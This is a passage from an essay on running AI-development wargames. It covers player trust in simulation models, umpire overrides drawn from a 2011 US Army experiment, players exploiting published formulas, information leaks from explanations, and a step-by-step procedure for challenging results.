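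Bohlen and colleagues also showed some people graphs of how the weather and the time of day affected the model's predictions. Of those who saw the graphs, 64 per cent chose the model, compared with 60 per cent of those who did not. This difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people may have looked at the graphs without working through them.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's. Dietvorst and colleagues had earlier found the same preference among people who knew nothing about an algorithm's record, but many turned against it once they had seen it make mistakes. Players in an AI exercise have no real takeoff to check a model against, so they are more likely to lose faith in it because a result seems absurd or hurts their side than because they have seen it make a mistake.

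Letting people adjust a result would not work as well in a competitive game. The people in these experiments were paid for accuracy, so they had no reason to push a prediction in one direction. Company A's player would want every delay to A shortened, and B's player would want it lengthened. Teams could instead help choose the inputs before play. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), people who can choose a forecasting model and its parameters may be more satisfied and adjust the results less afterwards. They do not always choose the best model, but they often avoid the worst ones. During play, a team could ask for a rerun and leave the decision to the umpire.

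### Overrides without a procedure

Players also notice how an umpire changes a computed result. Yanoschik (2011) warns in *Improving Virtual / Constructive Training and Experimentation with Human Adjudication* that participants lose confidence in a simulation when staff override it on the spur of the moment. The example is a March 2011 US Army experiment with 496 participants and five simulation models running together. Such simulations can produce absurd results, such as a pistol bullet that destroys a tank, so the organisers agreed in advance how to correct them.

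A player who objected to a result filled in a slip with the time, the units involved and the correction they wanted. A neutral team then investigated. Yanoschik recommends that such a team include someone from each side, a technical expert, an analyst, a recorder and a leader who knows the real equipment.

Checking with both sides matters because a player may blame the software for an opponent's good move. In another experiment at the same laboratory, a player wanted 15 dead soldiers back because an enemy had "appeared out of nowhere". The other side explained that its soldier had spent about four hours creeping into position unnoticed. Other requests were easier to grant. In the 2011 experiment, staff restored a helicopter that had crashed because its operator had left the controls after a tornado warning.

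A log of these corrections prevents errors in the analysis. If the enemy destroys ten tanks, staff restore four, and the enemy destroys those four again, the software may report 14 losses. The same error could occur in an AI exercise if an umpire cancelled a theft of model weights and the spreadsheet still counted it.

The procedure only partly succeeded. Players began to skip the slip and go straight to the control room to argue. Many of the slips they did submit were incomplete or made no sense, and the staff had no way to tell every site about a correction. Yanoschik did not measure the players' confidence, so the warning about lost credibility rests on professional experience.

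An AI exercise can borrow the slip and the log, but a session for a dozen players can't spare six people to hear appeals. An umpire who restores a tank destroyed by a pistol is correcting a clear mistake, but nobody knows whether A's safety order should delay A by 11 days or 55. An umpire who changes one figure to the other is replacing the designer's opinion with their own, and should tell the players so.

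### Players who exploit the formula

One objection to openness is that players can exploit what they see. A player who can read the worked round's formulas will notice sooner that B loses nothing by stopping its own research just before a theft. In the simulator experiments, a higher score from seeing the model's structure counted as a success, but in an exercise it might only mean that a team had learned to beat the model, as Compton and colleagues fear.

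Hiding the formulas would prevent only part of this. Players can learn them by trial over several rounds, and someone who builds such models professionally would start with a large advantage over a diplomat. Printing the formulas on a sheet gives both the same information. If the designer circulates the sheet a week early, someone may also find the trick with the theft in time for the designer to remove it.

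There is little evidence that seeing how a model works makes players far better at exploiting it. The student prime ministers who saw the diagram scored no higher than those who used only the sliders. But they were managing a whole economy, and a formula with one square root is much easier to exploit.

Some of this behaviour is also realistic. A real company would work out how much research it would lose by moving chips to safety before deciding whether to move them. The umpire should step in when an order succeeds only because the spreadsheet leaves something out, and should announce this rule before play. Drawing a parameter's value in secret also helps, because players then know how the model works but not exactly how much they will lose by giving an order.

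### Explanations that reveal secret orders

A full explanation can also reveal what a rival has done. If B secretly steals A's software and the umpire explains why A's lead has fallen to 2.0, A's player learns about the theft. Announcing a figure without an explanation can have the same effect. Anyone with the formulas and B's starting figures can calculate that B's own research would raise its effective compute only to 0.77, so if the umpire announces 1.47, they can work out that B must have got software from elsewhere.

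The umpire can avoid most of this by telling each team only what its own organisation would know. A's research delay depends only on A's compute and labour, so A's player can see the whole calculation without learning anything about B. The umpire could give A an intelligence estimate of B's position, such as an effective compute between 0.6 and 1.6, and A could use an order to get a narrower one.

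Shared resources make it harder to explain a result without revealing other players' actions. If player A orders 1,000 chips and receives 600, any honest explanation suggests that someone else was buying. A real company would probably learn this from its supplier, so the umpire can say that chips were scarce without naming the buyer.

Challenges can leak information too. When players in the 2011 experiment went to the control room to argue, they might have seen what the enemy was doing there. A team should submit its challenge in writing, and the umpire should discuss it away from the screen that shows everyone's figures. After the last round, the umpire can open all the records so that players can check whether the partial explanations were true. Until then they have to take some rulings on trust, which will be hardest for a team that has just lost heavily because of an order it can't see.

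### A procedure for challenges

Suppose A's player thinks that 26 days is too long a delay for the safety order. A challenge could work as follows:

1. Before play, every team receives a one-page sheet with the formulas, the value of each input, its plausible range and its source. The teams try some practice orders and may propose changes.
2. After the umpire announces a result, the teams have three minutes to challenge it. They can't return to it once they have submitted their next orders.
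3. The challenger names the disputed input on a slip, proposes another value and gives a reason. "The delay is unfair" is not enough. A's player writes that labour should have three-quarters of the weight in the research formula instead of half, because AI now does most of the work.
4. An assistant reruns the round with that one change, applied to both companies. A's delay falls to 12 days. A's lead over B also grows, from 3.8 to 5.4, because A has more AI-assisted labour than B.
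5. The umpire accepts the new value, rejects it or chooses another, and gives a reason. Here the umpire could reject it because METR puts labour's share at 12 to 35 per cent. At 35 per cent, the delay would be 35 days, so this evidence counts against A.
6. The assistant logs the original result, the challenge, the rerun, the ruling and the reason, even if the umpire rejects the challenge. If the umpire changes a value, the new one applies to every company in later rounds.

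Players have to challenge a result early because a game is hard to rewind. *Adjudication* points out that a player who got into trouble by being aggressive may play more cautiously on a second attempt. Analysts must also keep two versions of events apart, and some software can't return to an earlier point at all. The notes describe a rule from matrix games that limits each player to their three best reasons when arguing a challenge.

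The rerun in step 4 should include the results that nobody disputed. A's player complained only about a delay, but the proposed weight would also have increased A's lead by more than 40 per cent. An umpire who checked only the delay might have granted the larger lead without noticing.

Challenges take time from play, so their number needs a limit. If four teams may each make two challenges per exercise, and each takes three minutes to settle, challenges use at most 24 minutes of a four-hour session, plus the three-minute window in each round. Teams with no objection can use that window to discuss their next orders.

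Some objections are about events that the spreadsheet leaves out. For example, B's player might argue that many of A's researchers would resign over the safety order. The slip should name the missing event and the input it would change, which here is A's labour. The umpire decides how many researchers, if any, resign, and the rerun shows the effect. If A lost a fifth of its AI-assisted labour at the start of the round, L would fall from 10 to 8, and the delay would rise from 26 days to about 40.
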